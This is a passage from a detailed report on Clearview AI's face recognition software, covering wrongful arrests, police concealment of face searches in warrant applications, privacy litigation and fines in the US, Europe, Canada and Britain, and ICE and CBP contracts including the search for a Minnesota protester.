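| Trevis Williams | Not reported | Eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier |
| Nijeer Parks | Not reported | DNA and fingerprint results that police did not wait for |

Kimberlee Williams's case could involve Clearview, but nobody has shown that it does. Someone had withdrawn money from other people's accounts at banks in Maryland in December 2019 and January 2020. A bank investigator sent a picture of the suspect to CrimeDex, the mailing list where Clearview had been advertising free trials. Somebody on the list ran a face search and sent back Williams's name. The ACLU does not say who ran the search or what software they used.

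All these people came to public notice because they could show they were innocent, often by proving they were somewhere else. A wrongly matched person who lives near the crime and spent that evening alone has no such proof, and may accept a plea bargain. The true number is therefore higher than 14, but it cannot be estimated from the known cases.

### What police tell judges and defendants

When Miami police arrested the protester accused of throwing rocks in 2020, they wrote in their report that they had identified her through "investigative means" and did not mention that they had used Clearview. Her lawyer told NBC Miami he did not know where the police had got her picture.

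A defence lawyer who reads such a phrase can't ask which photo the police searched with, who else the software returned or who chose among the results. The answers matter because the other candidates are possible suspects, and because they may show that a later line-up was unfair. Police can reply that a search is only a tip, that they don't report every tip, and that the case in court depends on the evidence they gathered afterwards. This argument is reasonable when that evidence is a fingerprint, but much weaker when it is an identification by a witness who picked the software's lookalike.

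The Supreme Court's 1963 decision in *Brady v. Maryland* requires prosecutors to give the defence evidence that could help it. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court applied this duty to face searches and ordered prosecutors to hand over details of how police had used the software. The ACLU has since raised the issue before the state's Supreme Court in another case, *State v. Miles*. But the rule helps only defendants who already suspect that police ran a face search, and Miami's police, for example, told few of the people they arrested about the searches.

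Information about how a suspect was identified can also be lost as a name passes from one police force to another. In Kimberlee Williams's case, the bank investigator told police in the first Maryland county that somebody had identified her "using facial recognition software". The investigator told police in two other counties only that someone had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first county's case. A detective in either of those counties could easily have mistaken the result of one anonymous search for an independent identification. According to Yu and Wessler, the police also concealed the search from the court when they applied for an arrest warrant.

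A warrant application can mislead a judge by what it leaves out. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reported in June 2026 that Robert Dillon, a resident of Fort Myers, Florida, told police he had been more than 300 miles away when a man allegedly tried to lure a child from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. His lawsuit, the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), alleges that the officer knew but did not tell the judge that the probe photo was of low quality and that a licence-plate database showed no sign of Dillon's vehicles in the county around that day. It also alleges that the officer left out that the suspect was supposed to be a "regular" at the restaurant, which was hardly possible for someone who lived so far away. The suit has only begun, and the police may dispute these claims.

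### The Cleveland murder case

On 14 February 2024 a man shot Blake Story twice in the back on a Cleveland street, in view of a police camera, and ran towards an apartment building at 403 East 152nd Street. Six days later, detectives watching a live camera saw a man with the same build, hairstyle, clothing and walk as the gunman leave the area of the building and go into a shop. They sent stills from the shop's video to a fusion center, an office that shares intelligence among police forces, which searched for the man with Clearview. The center replied that he was a "likely match" for Qeyeon Tolbert. The detectives learned that Tolbert was on parole and believed that his registered address was an apartment in that building.

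Detective Michael Legg asked for a search warrant the same day. He wrote in the affidavit that police had "received an identification" through the fusion center, and did not mention face recognition. A judge signed the warrant. Officers found a 9 mm pistol and a black Adidas jumpsuit in the apartment, and they arrested Tolbert. His lawyers argued that Legg had presented a lead as an identification and hidden where it came from.

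In January 2025 the trial judge excluded all the evidence police had found. He compared the fusion center to an anonymous informant whose information was "admittedly unreliable". Prosecutors appealed. They said they could not convict Tolbert without the evidence, The Record reported.

In *State v. Tolbert* (2025), three judges of the Ohio Court of Appeals reversed the ruling in September but did not hold that the warrant was valid. They sent the case back because the trial judge had not answered the questions the law required. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Franks v. Delaware*, a court first asks whether the officer made a false statement deliberately or with reckless disregard for the truth. An omission counts if the officer meant to mislead the judge or recklessly ignored the risk of doing so. The court then removes the false part and asks whether the rest of the affidavit still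 gives probable cause, meaning a fair probability that police will find evidence at that address. Ohio also has a rule about conclusions that an officer presents as facts. The more such a conclusion matters and the more complicated the reasoning behind it, the more important it is that the judge can test it.

"Received an identification" looks misleading by either test, since Legg had received several photos of several people and an email describing only a likely match. Whether the warrant would be valid without that phrase is less clear. Police had watched the gunman run towards the building, and had seen a man who looked like him go in and out of its front door. The defence replied that on the night of the shooting the cameras showed the suspect entering and leaving a different building, number 363, and that Legg had also left this out.

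If the parole record was right, it was better corroboration than anything the police had in the Fargo case. Few lookalikes from a gallery of billions would happen to have the address that detectives were already watching, so the man in the shop was probably Tolbert. His lawyers said that the state's report did not list that apartment as his parole address. But even a perfect match could show only who went to the shop. The link between him and the gunman depended on the detectives' judgement of his clothes, build and walk.

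The trial court suppressed the evidence a second time, and prosecutors appealed again. That appeal was pending in April 2026, when the ACLU, the Innocence Project and a national association of defence lawyers filed their brief.

Part of the dispute is over a disclaimer on the search report, which sensibly told investigators to treat results as leads and verify them independently. It also said that the results were "not intended or permitted to be used as admissible evidence" in court or in any court filing, and that officers should not share them outside their agency. The trial court held that a warrant application is a court filing, while prosecutors argue that it isn't. A detective who describes the search to the judge breaks the terms of the report, but he may mislead the judge if he leaves it out. He can avoid this problem by gathering enough other evidence to leave the match out. A disclaimer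 that required officers to disclose the search in every warrant application would protect defendants better.

### Suing over an arrest

People who sue after a wrongful arrest have had mixed results. Woodruff lost in August 2025, when a federal judge ruled that her lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause. The carjacking victim had picked her from the line-up, and the officer did not immediately know of anything that ruled her out. The judge also wrote that face searches "may be fundamentally unreliable". Woodruff's lawyer said he would appeal, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025).

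Osorio did better. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested him over a forged cheque, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that on 6 November a federal judge refused to dismiss his suit. The judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone has committed a crime. He also refused, at this stage, to give the detective qualified immunity, which protects officials from lawsuits unless they violated clearly established rights. The detective can still win at trial. The report does not name the software.

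The two rulings are compatible, but their combined effect is unfortunate. An officer who arrests on a match alone may have to pay damages, but showing the match to a witness first makes the officer much safer in court, even though the line-up may add little. Courts could avoid this by asking how a suspect came to be in the line-up before giving the witness's choice its usual weight.

### Crimes solved and a defendant cleared

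The best documented success is the Las Vegas child-abuse case, in which Clearview found a photo from a bodybuilding convention. Investigators probably would not have found the man without it, since searches of criminal databases had already failed, and a child was at risk until they did. The photo led them to a supplements company they could question, not directly to a suspect's name, so a false match would probably have been ruled out when they phoned the company.

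Clearview has also helped a defendant. The BBC reported in 2023 on Andrew Conlyn, whose friend died when their car hit palm trees in Florida in 2017. A passer-by pulled Conlyn from the wreck and left without giving a statement. Conlyn said he had been the passenger, but prosecutors charged him with vehicular homicide. His lawyer had a picture of the passer-by from a police body camera, and shortly before the trial Ton-That let him run it through Clearview, which found the man within seconds. The man said he had taken Conlyn out of the passenger seat, and prosecutors dropped the charges. The defence needed the chief executive's agreement to run a search that police could have run themselves.

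These cases are strong evidence that the tool can do things that others can't, but they don't show how often it does. Miami's police told the BBC that it had helped to solve several murders, but gave no figures that an outsider could check. For a fair comparison, researchers would need to know how many searches led to the right person, how often police would have found that person anyway, and how many innocent people police questioned, watched or arrested after a match.

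Ton-That's comparison of one false arrest with more than a million searches is a poor measure of the error rate, because many searches return nothing or are tests. In Miami, about 7 per cent of searches led to an arrest. If that rate held nationally, the 2 million searches the company claimed in 2024 would have produced about 150,000 arrests. If only one in a thousand of those was a mistake, there would be about 150 wrongful arrests. Both assumptions are guesses, but the known cases don't rule them out, because most defendants never learn that police used a face search.

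Some critics would reject the comparison even with good data. *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025) gives the view of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that the technology is too dangerous for police to use even if it is fully accurate. People who only want to know whether it does more good than harm could learn a lot from a small study. Clearview now requires a case number for each search, so an auditor could take a random sample from the logs, match each search to its case file, and find out what happened to everyone whose photo the officers took seriously.

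## Privacy law and the database of scraped photos

The wrongful-arrest suits concern what police did after a match. Privacy regulators and other plaintiffs have made the more basic complaint that Clearview had no right to build its gallery. Most rulings have favoured them, but the gallery has kept growing.

### The search engine comparison

Clearview begins its defence by noting that the photos are public. Google copies public pages, indexes them and returns links, and Clearview argues that it does the same for faces. Some facts in the Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner v Clearview AI Incorporated* (2025), a British appeal ruling, support the comparison. Clearview's crawlers, the programs that visit websites, can't open password-protected pages, and the company doesn't program them to get round the privacy settings on social media accounts. They also skip tens of thousands of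 adult sites.

Other facts weaken the comparison. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to give crawlers instructions to stay away. Clearview's own open-web crawler follows them, but the company also uses contractors whose scrapers target single sites and ignore the instructions. The crawlers also save the name and description on a social media profile along with the photo, which seems to conflict with Ekeland's statement to Markey that the company did not match photos with names.

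The main disagreement is about the face template. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, gives special protection to biometric data used to identify people. A company generally needs explicit consent to process this data, unless one of a few narrow exceptions applies. BIPA also requires consent. Regulators reason that someone who posts a holiday picture has agreed to let people look at it, but not to let a company measure their face so that strangers can identify them from any other picture.

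Clearview can fairly argue that the template of a single photo contains nothing that was not already in the photo, but this does not answer the objection to linking every photo of the same person. Being a search engine would not exempt Clearview from European privacy law either. The EU's highest court ruled in 2014 that Google is responsible for the personal data in its search results and must sometimes remove links on request.

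### The First Amendment defence

In the United States, Clearview argues that the Constitution protects its work. The argument has some support in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law restricting the sale of data about doctors' prescriptions and treated creating and sharing information as speech. Clearview says that it gathers public information, analyses it and passes on the result, and that a law requiring consent from billions of strangers amounts to a ban.

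Between 2020 and 2022, judges in Vermont, Illinois and the federal court in Chicago refused to dismiss cases against Clearview on free-speech grounds. The Illinois and Chicago judges accepted that Clearview's work was partly speech, but found that BIPA regulates the creation of face templates whatever the photos show. They therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must serve an important interest and not burden much more speech than it needs to. BIPA met this test because it leaves Clearview free to copy and display public photos and requires permission only for the templates.

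These rulings came before any trial, and the defence may be harder to reject in other cases. BIPA has no exception for the press, so a reporter who computed a template to identify a man attacking someone in a video might need the attacker's consent. A court would probably find that harder to accept than restricting a company that sells searches.

Vermont has no equivalent of BIPA, so its attorney general sued in March 2020 under the state's consumer protection law. A judge let most of the case proceed that September. Biometric Update's *Clearview AI faces more legal uncertainty in UK and US* reports a Vermont suit filed in April 2025, which may be a new case or a continuation of the first. If the state wins, the court could ban Clearview from operating there.

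### The settlement with the ACLU

BIPA is stronger than most American privacy laws because the people affected can sue. Courts can award $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one, without proof of financial loss. Even a single $1,000 award to each of Illinois's roughly 12.5 million residents would total $12.5 billion.

The ACLU sued Clearview in an Illinois court in May 2020 and asked for limits on the business instead of damages. Their May 2022 settlement bars Clearview nationwide from giving private companies or individuals access to its database, except in ways that comply with BIPA. Clearview also agreed to stop selling access to Illinois police for five years, to stop giving officers trial accounts without their employers' knowledge, and to let Illinois residents opt out.

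This settlement changed the business more than any fine has. According to *In re Clearview AI* (2026), a ruling by the federal appeals court in Chicago, Clearview was selling to Macy's in 2020 but has sold only to government agencies and their contractors since the settlement at the latest. The settlement left the gallery of scraped photos in place and did not restrict police outside Illinois, and its five-year limit on Illinois police ends in 2027.

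After the settlement, Clearview also tried to keep Illinois out of the gallery. The British tribunal's findings describe how:

- It blocked searches of photos whose location data placed them in Illinois.
- It drew a "geofence" around the state, so that the software would discard new photos taken inside it.
- It stopped making templates from photos with other data linking them to Illinois.
- It stopped making templates from photos on servers with Illinois addresses, or on websites with words such as "Chicago" in the address.

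These filters probably miss most Illinois residents. Social media sites usually strip out location data when someone uploads a photo, and Clearview estimated in January 2022 that only 2 per cent of its images still had any. If a woman in Chicago posts a picture on a site whose servers are in another state, it might get past all four filters. But they would exclude a photo that a tourist took in Illinois if it kept its location data. An Illinois resident who wants to be sure of staying out of the search results has to opt out.

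### A 23 per cent stake in Clearview

Other people sued Clearview for money in eleven proposed class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of many. These lawsuits were combined in the federal court in Chicago. The combined case covered everyone in the United States whose biometric data was in Clearview's database, with separate groups for residents of Illinois, California, New York and Virginia, whose state laws gave them stronger claims.

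The mediator, a retired judge, said Clearview could not pay a judgment even in the tens of millions of dollars. According to a court memo quoted in Biometric Update's *US biometric data privacy lawsuit against Clearview concludes after 5 years*, investment and government contracts "had dried up during the litigation". The two sides therefore agreed that the class would receive the value of a 23 per cent stake in Clearview if the company went public, merged or was sold.

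If none of this happened, a court-appointed settlement master could sell the stake to someone else or, until 30 September 2027, demand 17 per cent of Clearview's revenue since the judge's final approval. The class's lawyers put the company's value in January 2024 at about $225 million, which made the stake worth about $51.75 million.

Each class member from Illinois would get ten shares of the money, each member from the other three states would get five, and every other member would get one. If the class covered the whole population and everybody took part, the payments would be tiny.

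| Where the person lives | Approximate population | Shares each | Payment each, before lawyers' fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 12.5 million | 10 | 73 cents |
| California, New York or Virginia | 67 million | 5 | 36 cents |
| Elsewhere in the United States | 250 million | 1 | 7 cents |

If one person in a hundred took part, the amounts would be a hundred times larger, about $73, $36 and $7. Even $73 is far below the $1,000 that BIPA allows, but a bankrupt Clearview might pay nothing.

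The judge approved the settlement on 20 March 2025, over the objections of attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, who complained mainly that the class might never be paid and that Clearview could carry on as before. In July, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025), a coalition of states told the appeals court that Clearview should at least have to let everyone in the country opt out.

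Public Citizen, a consumer group, represented two class members who appealed. It argued that the settlement in effect made people endorse the activity they had sued over. Wainer similarly argues in *Take It at Face Value* that the company's success depends on the harms the class complained of. The more faces Clearview sold access to, the more its victims would receive.

### Why the appeals court undid the deal

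The Seventh Circuit vacated the approval on 13 July 2026 on the narrower ground that nobody had bargained for the people getting one share. All the class representatives who approved the settlement lived in one of the four favoured states, and no lawyer acted only for people elsewhere. The fund was fixed, so every extra share for an Illinois resident reduced someone else's payment. The judges thought larger payments for Illinois residents might well be fair, because BIPA claims are stronger, but without that bargaining they could not tell whether ten to one was the right ratio.

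The judges also called it a potential "red flag" that none of the eight original representatives had agreed to the deal. The lead lawyers had replaced them with four new representatives. The lead lawyers said the original representatives' attorneys had wanted other strategies, such as settling only for limits on the business, or going to trial even if that bankrupted the company.

The court rejected the objections that mattered most to privacy groups, finding nothing inherently wrong with paying people through a stake in the company or with a settlement that did not restrict the business. The nationwide class had no BIPA claim, its unjust enrichment claim was speculative, and the ACLU settlement already barred most private sales. The judges left legislators to decide whether the business should exist.

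The case has gone back to the Chicago court. The parties can negotiate again, with a separate representative and lawyer for people outside the four states, or continue towards a trial. If they agree on similar terms, the judge will have to examine Clearview's finances and consider why the first eight representatives left. Clearview still faces the claims the settlement would have ended. Dividing a settlement more fairly will not increase its total value, and the people whose photos are in the database have so far received nothing from the case.

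### Findings and fines abroad

Canada's federal privacy commissioner and three provincial counterparts published joint findings against Clearview in February 2021. They decided that a photo on social media is not "publicly available" in the sense that exempts a company from asking for consent. They also found Clearview's purpose inappropriate, so consent alone would not have been enough. In December the three provincial commissioners ordered Clearview to stop and to delete what it had collected in their provinces.

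The search engine argument later partly succeeded in Alberta, where a judge agreed in May 2025 that the province's exception for public information was so narrow that it infringed freedom of expression, since the law would also restrict ordinary search engines. But he rejected Clearview's claim that Alberta's privacy law did not apply to the company. Separately, the Federal Court of Appeal revived a proposed class action, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview takes fresh legal hits over Canada class action, UK fine*.

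Australia's regulator ordered Clearview in 2021 to stop collecting images of Australians' faces and destroy those it had. Clearview appealed, lost on the main points before a tribunal in May 2023, and dropped its challenge that August. A year later the privacy commissioner announced she would take no further action, though the company had not shown that it had complied.

European regulators imposed the largest fines, most of them after Privacy International, noyb and other campaign groups filed coordinated complaints in May 2021.

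| Regulator | Year | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | £7,552,800 (about €9 million) |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2022 | €20 million, and €5.2 million in 2023 for ignoring the order |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million, with up to €5.1 million more for continued breaches |

These fines total more than €100 million, roughly half of what the class's lawyers thought the company was worth in early 2024. None of the regulators has reported receiving the money. In the Czech article *60 miliard tváří*, Vlačihová calls the case a test of Europe's tools for enforcing the GDPR and judges that it is going badly.

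### Why the fines go unpaid

Clearview has no European office, staff or known assets, so a European court has nothing to seize if the company doesn't pay a fine. The regulator would need an American court to collect the money, and American courts traditionally refuse to enforce other countries' penalties. The GDPR requires many foreign companies to appoint a representative in the EU, but a company that ignores a fine can also ignore this requirement.

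The company also denies that the fines are valid. When the UK announced its penalty, Clearview's lawyer Lee Wolosky called it "incorrect as a matter of law" and said the company did no business in the UK, according to Computer Weekly. The fines have still closed the European market to Clearview, because any European police force that signed up would risk a penalty of its own, like the one Sweden imposed on its police. Europeans' photos remain in Clearview's database.

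When the Dutch regulator announced its fine against Clearview in September 2024, it said it was examining whether it could hold the company's directors personally responsible. In October 2025 the campaign group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. A conviction could matter more to the managers than an unpaid fine does to the company, because they may want to travel to Europe.

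Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has also prohibited AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases through untargeted scraping of photos from the internet or security cameras. "Untargeted" means collecting faces in bulk instead of looking for particular people. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

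The ban avoids the argument about consent, but it probably has little effect on Clearview's present business. The Act mainly covers systems that are sold or used in the EU, or whose results are used there. An American company that copies a Spaniard's photo and shows it to a detective in Texas may fall outside it. The GDPR reaches further because it can apply to a foreign company that has no European customers. British courts have spent four years deciding how far it extends.

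### The British case

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) investigated Clearview jointly with Australia's regulator. It proposed a fine of more than £17 million in November 2021, then fined the company £7.55 million in May 2022 and ordered it to delete UK residents' data. By then the commissioner was John Edwards, who had questioned New Zealand's police about their Clearview trial when he was privacy commissioner there.

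Clearview appealed on the ground that the ICO had no power over it. The UK kept the GDPR's wording when it left the EU, so the law covers a foreign company if its use of personal data is "related to" monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. Another provision excludes activities that fell outside the scope of EU law. Clearview could therefore win by showing either that its use of data was not related to such monitoring or that the exclusion applied.

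The First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the regulator, ruled for Clearview in October 2023, nearly a year after the hearing. It reasoned that a description of behaviour needs a verb. A person's name or height is not behaviour, but where they are, what they are doing and whom they are with can be. The tribunal found that police who use Clearview monitor behaviour, because they look for such things. It found that Clearview itself does not, because sorting templates by similarity is a mathematical exercise that does not show what anyone did.

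Clearview's work was still closely related to the monitoring by police, so it met the first test. But the company won on the second, because its customers were foreign law enforcement and security bodies and their contractors. The Record's *UK ICO to appeal court decision Clearview AI* quotes Clearview's general counsel, Jack Mulcaire, as saying the ruling "vindicated the common-sense position" that the ICO had no jurisdiction.

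The Upper Tribunal reversed the earlier ruling in October 2025. It read the exclusion as covering only powers that EU member states had kept for themselves, which does not exempt a private American company merely because it sells to foreign police. The ICO had pointed out an odd consequence of the earlier ruling. If a British police force used Clearview, special rules would govern the police, but nothing would govern the company.

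The judges also held that Clearview itself monitors behaviour. The ICO's barrister had compared it with a hotel that records its lobby on camera. The hotel monitors its guests even if nobody ever watches the recording, because it made the recording so that someone could. Clearview likewise collects photos and sorts them by face so that customers can look people up later.

The evidence included 93 pages on one man. The photos and text showed him with a child, with a possible partner, smoking, drinking, performing a particular song, holding many banknotes, in the driver's seat of a car, with a handgun tucked into his belt or pocket, and in police mugshots. Clearview had gathered all this before any customer searched for him.

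The lobby comparison is imperfect because a hotel chooses where to point its camera, while Clearview copies pictures that other people took and posted, sometimes years earlier. A newspaper's photo archive also keeps dated pictures of people for later use, and few would call that monitoring. The tribunal's point about sorting answers this objection well, since an archive does not bring together every picture of the same stranger. But the tribunal's definition of monitoring is broad enough that other companies will want to know how far it extends.

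British users ran 721 searches during trials between June 2019 and March 2020. These might have given the ICO its simplest basis for jurisdiction, but it had not properly argued the point at the first hearing, and the Upper Tribunal refused to reopen the question.

### The argument in the Court of Appeal

Clearview appealed again, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, sets out three questions, relying on the written argument of Privacy International, which supports the regulator:

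1. Does Clearview itself monitor people's behaviour?
2. If not, is its work "related to" monitoring by its customers?
3. If so, does it escape the law because those customers are foreign states?

To succeed in its appeal, Clearview has to win on the first question and on either the second or the third. The first is whether a face search only identifies someone or is also a way of monitoring what they do. If the court agrees with the Upper Tribunal on that question, the appeal fails.

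On the second question, the company's barrister conceded to the Upper Tribunal that Clearview would be in "grave difficulty" if the ordinary meaning of the words decided it. She argued that courts should read a law narrowly when it applies abroad. That concern is reasonable, because few people would want every country's privacy rules to bind every website. The tribunal answered that legislators had written this provision specifically to cover foreign companies.

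No judgment had appeared by early December 2026. If the ICO wins, the case returns to the First-tier Tribunal, which would then decide whether Clearview broke the law and whether the fine was right. If Clearview wins, a foreign company could build a face database that includes British residents and sell it to foreign governments without answering to the UK regulator.

### Getting out of the gallery

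Clearview risks more in Britain than a fine, which it might never pay. It argued that an order to delete data could end its business, according to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026). Finding the right photos would probably be difficult, because the gallery does not record where people live and has too little location data to identify British faces reliably. Clearview could delete photos from British websites and profiles, but that would miss a Londoner in a friend's picture on an American site. To be sure of removing everyone in Britain, it might have to delete nearly the whole gallery.

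People who ask to be removed from the database send the company a headshot, but opting out is a weak substitute for consent. They have to know that the company exists and trust it to use the picture only to keep them out. If the block depends on a stored template of their face, opting out does not destroy all their data either.

The right to opt out depends on where a person lives. Clearview appears to have stopped offering it to UK residents, since the First-tier Tribunal described that service in the past tense. In the United States, the company extended its Illinois programme to other states, or stopped doing business in them, when new privacy laws required it. According to the Seventh Circuit, its opt-out covers California and Virginia but not yet New York, where the State Senate passed a biometric privacy bill on 3 June 2026.

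## Laws on police use and the federal immigration agencies

The privacy laws that Clearview has fought over mostly apply to companies, not to its police customers. The requirements officers must meet before a face search depend mainly on where they work, and federal agents face the fewest limits.

### What federal law requires

In much of the United States, police can run a face search on a photo of a stranger without a judge's permission or evidence of a crime. As of December 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed any laws on police face searches, though members keep proposing them. In early 2026, Markey, two other Democratic senators and Representative Pramila Jayapal introduced the ICE Out of Our Faces Act. The bill would bar ICE and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) from using face recognition and make them delete the data they had collected with it, according to FedScoop's *CBP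 to strengthen ‘tactical targeting,’ ‘counter-network analysis’ with Clearview AI*.

The Fourth Amendment generally requires a warrant when police intrude on something a person can reasonably expect to keep private. The Supreme Court wrote in 1973 that nobody can expect his face to be "a mystery to the world". Police can also argue that looking at the photos in Clearview's gallery does not intrude on anyone's privacy, because the photos were already on public websites.

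The best reply comes from *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). The Court held that police need a warrant to get a week or more of a person's phone location records, even though the phone company already has them, because the records together reveal so much about the person's life. A Clearview search can also gather years of scattered photos, as the 93 pages on one man in the British case show. But the Court called its ruling narrow, and people choose to post many of their photos, while phones record their location automatically. The comparison is stronger for photos that someone else posted, like the street scene in which Hill was a passer-by. The Supreme Court has not decided the question.

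Other constitutional rights may apply. In a law review article on police face recognition, Hu (2025) considers anonymity and free association, due process, self-incrimination and the right to confront witnesses. A person can use these arguments only if they know about the search.

### What states and cities require

By the end of 2024 about fifteen states had a law on police face recognition, and many cities had their own rules.

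In 2019 San Francisco banned city departments from using face recognition. The ordinance also forbids them to use information that comes from it, so police officers can't lawfully ask another force to search for them. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that the city's police had asked other forces for searches at least five times, without getting a match. Police in Austin, Texas, which adopted a ban in 2020, had received the results of at least 13 searches from a neighbouring force. The reporters could count only requests that had left a record, so the true numbers may be higher.

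Montana has required a warrant for most police face searches since 2023. Maine's 2021 law instead requires probable cause to believe that the unidentified person in the photo committed a serious crime, with exceptions such as identifying the dead. Police there must also send requests through state officials, who can search driver's licence photos or ask the FBI, so a Maine detective can't simply subscribe to Clearview. There is little public evidence of how well police in either state comply.

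New Orleans shows how a serious-crime limit can fail. In 2022 the city replaced a ban with an ordinance that allowed face searches for violent crimes, through a state-run center. In 2025 the Post found that officers had been getting automatic alerts from a private camera network that scanned the street for wanted people, and that some of the resulting arrests were for non-violent offences. A limit that a department sets for itself is even easier to relax. In December 2025 Dallas police were considering using Clearview for trespassing and package theft, according to *Clearview AI*, Biometric Update's page of news about the company.

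Washington State requires agencies that used face recognition on a defendant to tell the defendant before trial. Elsewhere a defendant may need a court order to find out. In July 2026, for example, a judge in Washington, D.C. ordered disclosure of Clearview's role in an arrest. As Miami's record shows, a disclosure duty is hard to enforce because the people it protects usually can't tell when police have ignored it.

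Alabama's 2022 law bars police from arresting someone on a face recognition match alone. Many departments have the same rule in their policies, but the Post reported in January 2025 that 15 departments in 12 states had arrested people after a match without independent evidence, in most cases against their own rules. An officer can also satisfy most versions of the rule with a line-up, though Indiana's law closes that gap.

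Neither these laws nor Clearview's settlement with the ACLU controls federal agents. Biometric Update points out that the settlement kept the app from Illinois police but not from ICE.

### What the immigration agencies bought

On 5 September 2025 ICE signed a contract with Clearview worth $3.75 million in its first year and up to $9.2 million if ICE extended it for a second. A year earlier it had placed an order worth at most $1.1 million. ICE did not seek competing bids for the new contract, saying that only Clearview could supply what it needed.

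According to the procurement record quoted by 404 Media, the software was for identifying victims and offenders in child sexual exploitation cases and in "assaults against law enforcement officers". ICE had long described its use of Clearview as mainly for child exploitation and cybercrime, so the second purpose was a significant addition. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project quotes broader contract wording, under which the software would support "a broad range of investigations", including finding and arresting suspects. That description could cover almost any criminal inquiry.

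Critics quoted by Biometric Update said that letting ICE search for people who assault officers would open the way to searches for protesters not suspected of violence. Their concern is reasonable, because a protest that ends in a scuffle with agents leaves many photos of people who were only present. ICE could answer that it has to identify people who attack its officers and may have only a photo of the attacker.

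CBP began testing Clearview in 2025. That June it bought access for two Border Patrol sectors, paying $30,000 for Spokane in Washington State and $15,000 for Yuma in Arizona. Under the February 2026 contract it paid $225,000 for 15 licences, or $15,000 each. Licences in Atlanta cost about $2,000 each in 2019. CBP's licences went to intelligence staff, including those at the National Targeting Center, which screens travellers and cargo.

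CBP gave the purposes as "tactical targeting" and "counter-network analysis". Biometric Update's *CBP embeds Clearview AI into tactical targeting operations* explains that "tactical targeting" refers to the intelligence and vetting work behind enforcement decisions. Counter-network analysis presumably means working out who is connected to whom. CBP also wrote that it wanted to identify and stop passengers who threaten national security, public safety or lawful trade. Unlike an officer identifying a robber on a video, an analyst who vets travellers or traces a network may search for many people who are not suspected of any crime.

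The Department of Homeland Security, which includes both agencies, states in its public inventory of AI systems that no enforcement action rests solely on a lead from the tool. In 2023 the department put a similar rule into a directive binding all its agencies. The Trump administration later rescinded it, according to a July 2026 court complaint by EPIC (2026). The inventory statement may still describe what CBP does, but an inventory entry is easier to change than a directive and harder to enforce.

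The CBP contract provides some oversight by requiring Clearview to report each user's name, email address, logins and total number of searches every month. Such reports could have exposed the hidden trial accounts of 2019, but a supervisor couldn't tell from them whom an analyst searched for or why. The contract also doesn't specify whether Clearview, CBP or both keep the photos that analysts upload.

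Department policy requires a preliminary privacy check for a system like this, and the contract mentions one. Biometric Update found no published privacy assessment specific to Clearview. Agencies don't normally publish preliminary checks, so CBP may have done one.

Clearview is one of several identification tools the immigration agencies use. ICE agents also carry Mobile Fortify, a phone app that scans faces or fingerprints in the street. Biometric Update reports that, according to internal documents, people cannot decline the scan, even if they are US citizens. Cushing and Masnick, in *Clearview stories*, quote 404 Media's account of a leaked document that lists face recognition among the tools available to ICE officials "agency wide".

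### The search for a Minnesota protester

The clearest evidence of how ICE has used Clearview since the new contract comes from a criminal case in Minnesota. During Operation Metro Surge, the administration's mass immigration raids in and around Minneapolis in the winter of 2025–26, many residents protested or followed agents to record them. Federal prosecutors later charged 15 people with conspiring to impede or injure officers, and all pleaded not guilty.

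On 13 August 2026 Kevin Riach, the lawyer for Isaac Sant, filed more than 100 pages of reports by HSI, the ICE branch that holds the Clearview contract. FOX 9, a local television station, reported in *Federal agents used facial recognition tech to compile protestor photos* that agents uploaded a photo of Sant and Clearview returned at least a dozen others. Some showed protest signs and other demonstrators, and one showed Sant in a bar. The HSI reports do not explain why agents wanted the pictures or what they did with them.

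Unicorn Riot's *DHS Facial Recognition Software Used Against Minnesota 15* traces the probe photo to a group chat on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Sant had posted a selfie there showing bruises from rubber bullets, and an undercover agent in the group downloaded it. Encryption protects messages as they travel between phones, but a government agent who is in the group can still see what others post.

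Riach says that some of the photos came from a stranger's Facebook page and show another man with his pregnant wife and young daughter, and that HSI's databases now link this family to Sant. If he is right, these were false matches, and the harm to the family would not be included in counts of wrongful arrests. The other man may never learn that his family's pictures are in a federal file about a protester. The bruises could have made Sant's face harder to match, but only the similarity scores would show whether they did.

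Democracy Docket's *Trump admin conducted major surveillance operation in Minnesota during protest crackdown* describes the wider inquiry, which the department called Operation Puppet Master. Undercover agents attended meetings in churches, a library and other public places, recorded some of them, and noted the names, ages and races of many people at a protest planning meeting. The department said it aimed to find "violent opportunists" who used the unrest as cover for attacks on officers and federal buildings. FOX 9 has found that many of the alleged assaults do not hold up in court.

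The government's best argument is that it was investigating a conspiracy against its officers and that a grand jury later indicted Sant. Identifying a suspect would fall within the purposes of the contract. But agents also kept pictures of Sant taken at demonstrations years earlier, which can reveal little about whether he conspired against officers in 2026. The search report is dated 21 January, a week before Operation Puppet Master began, so it may belong to an earlier inquiry.

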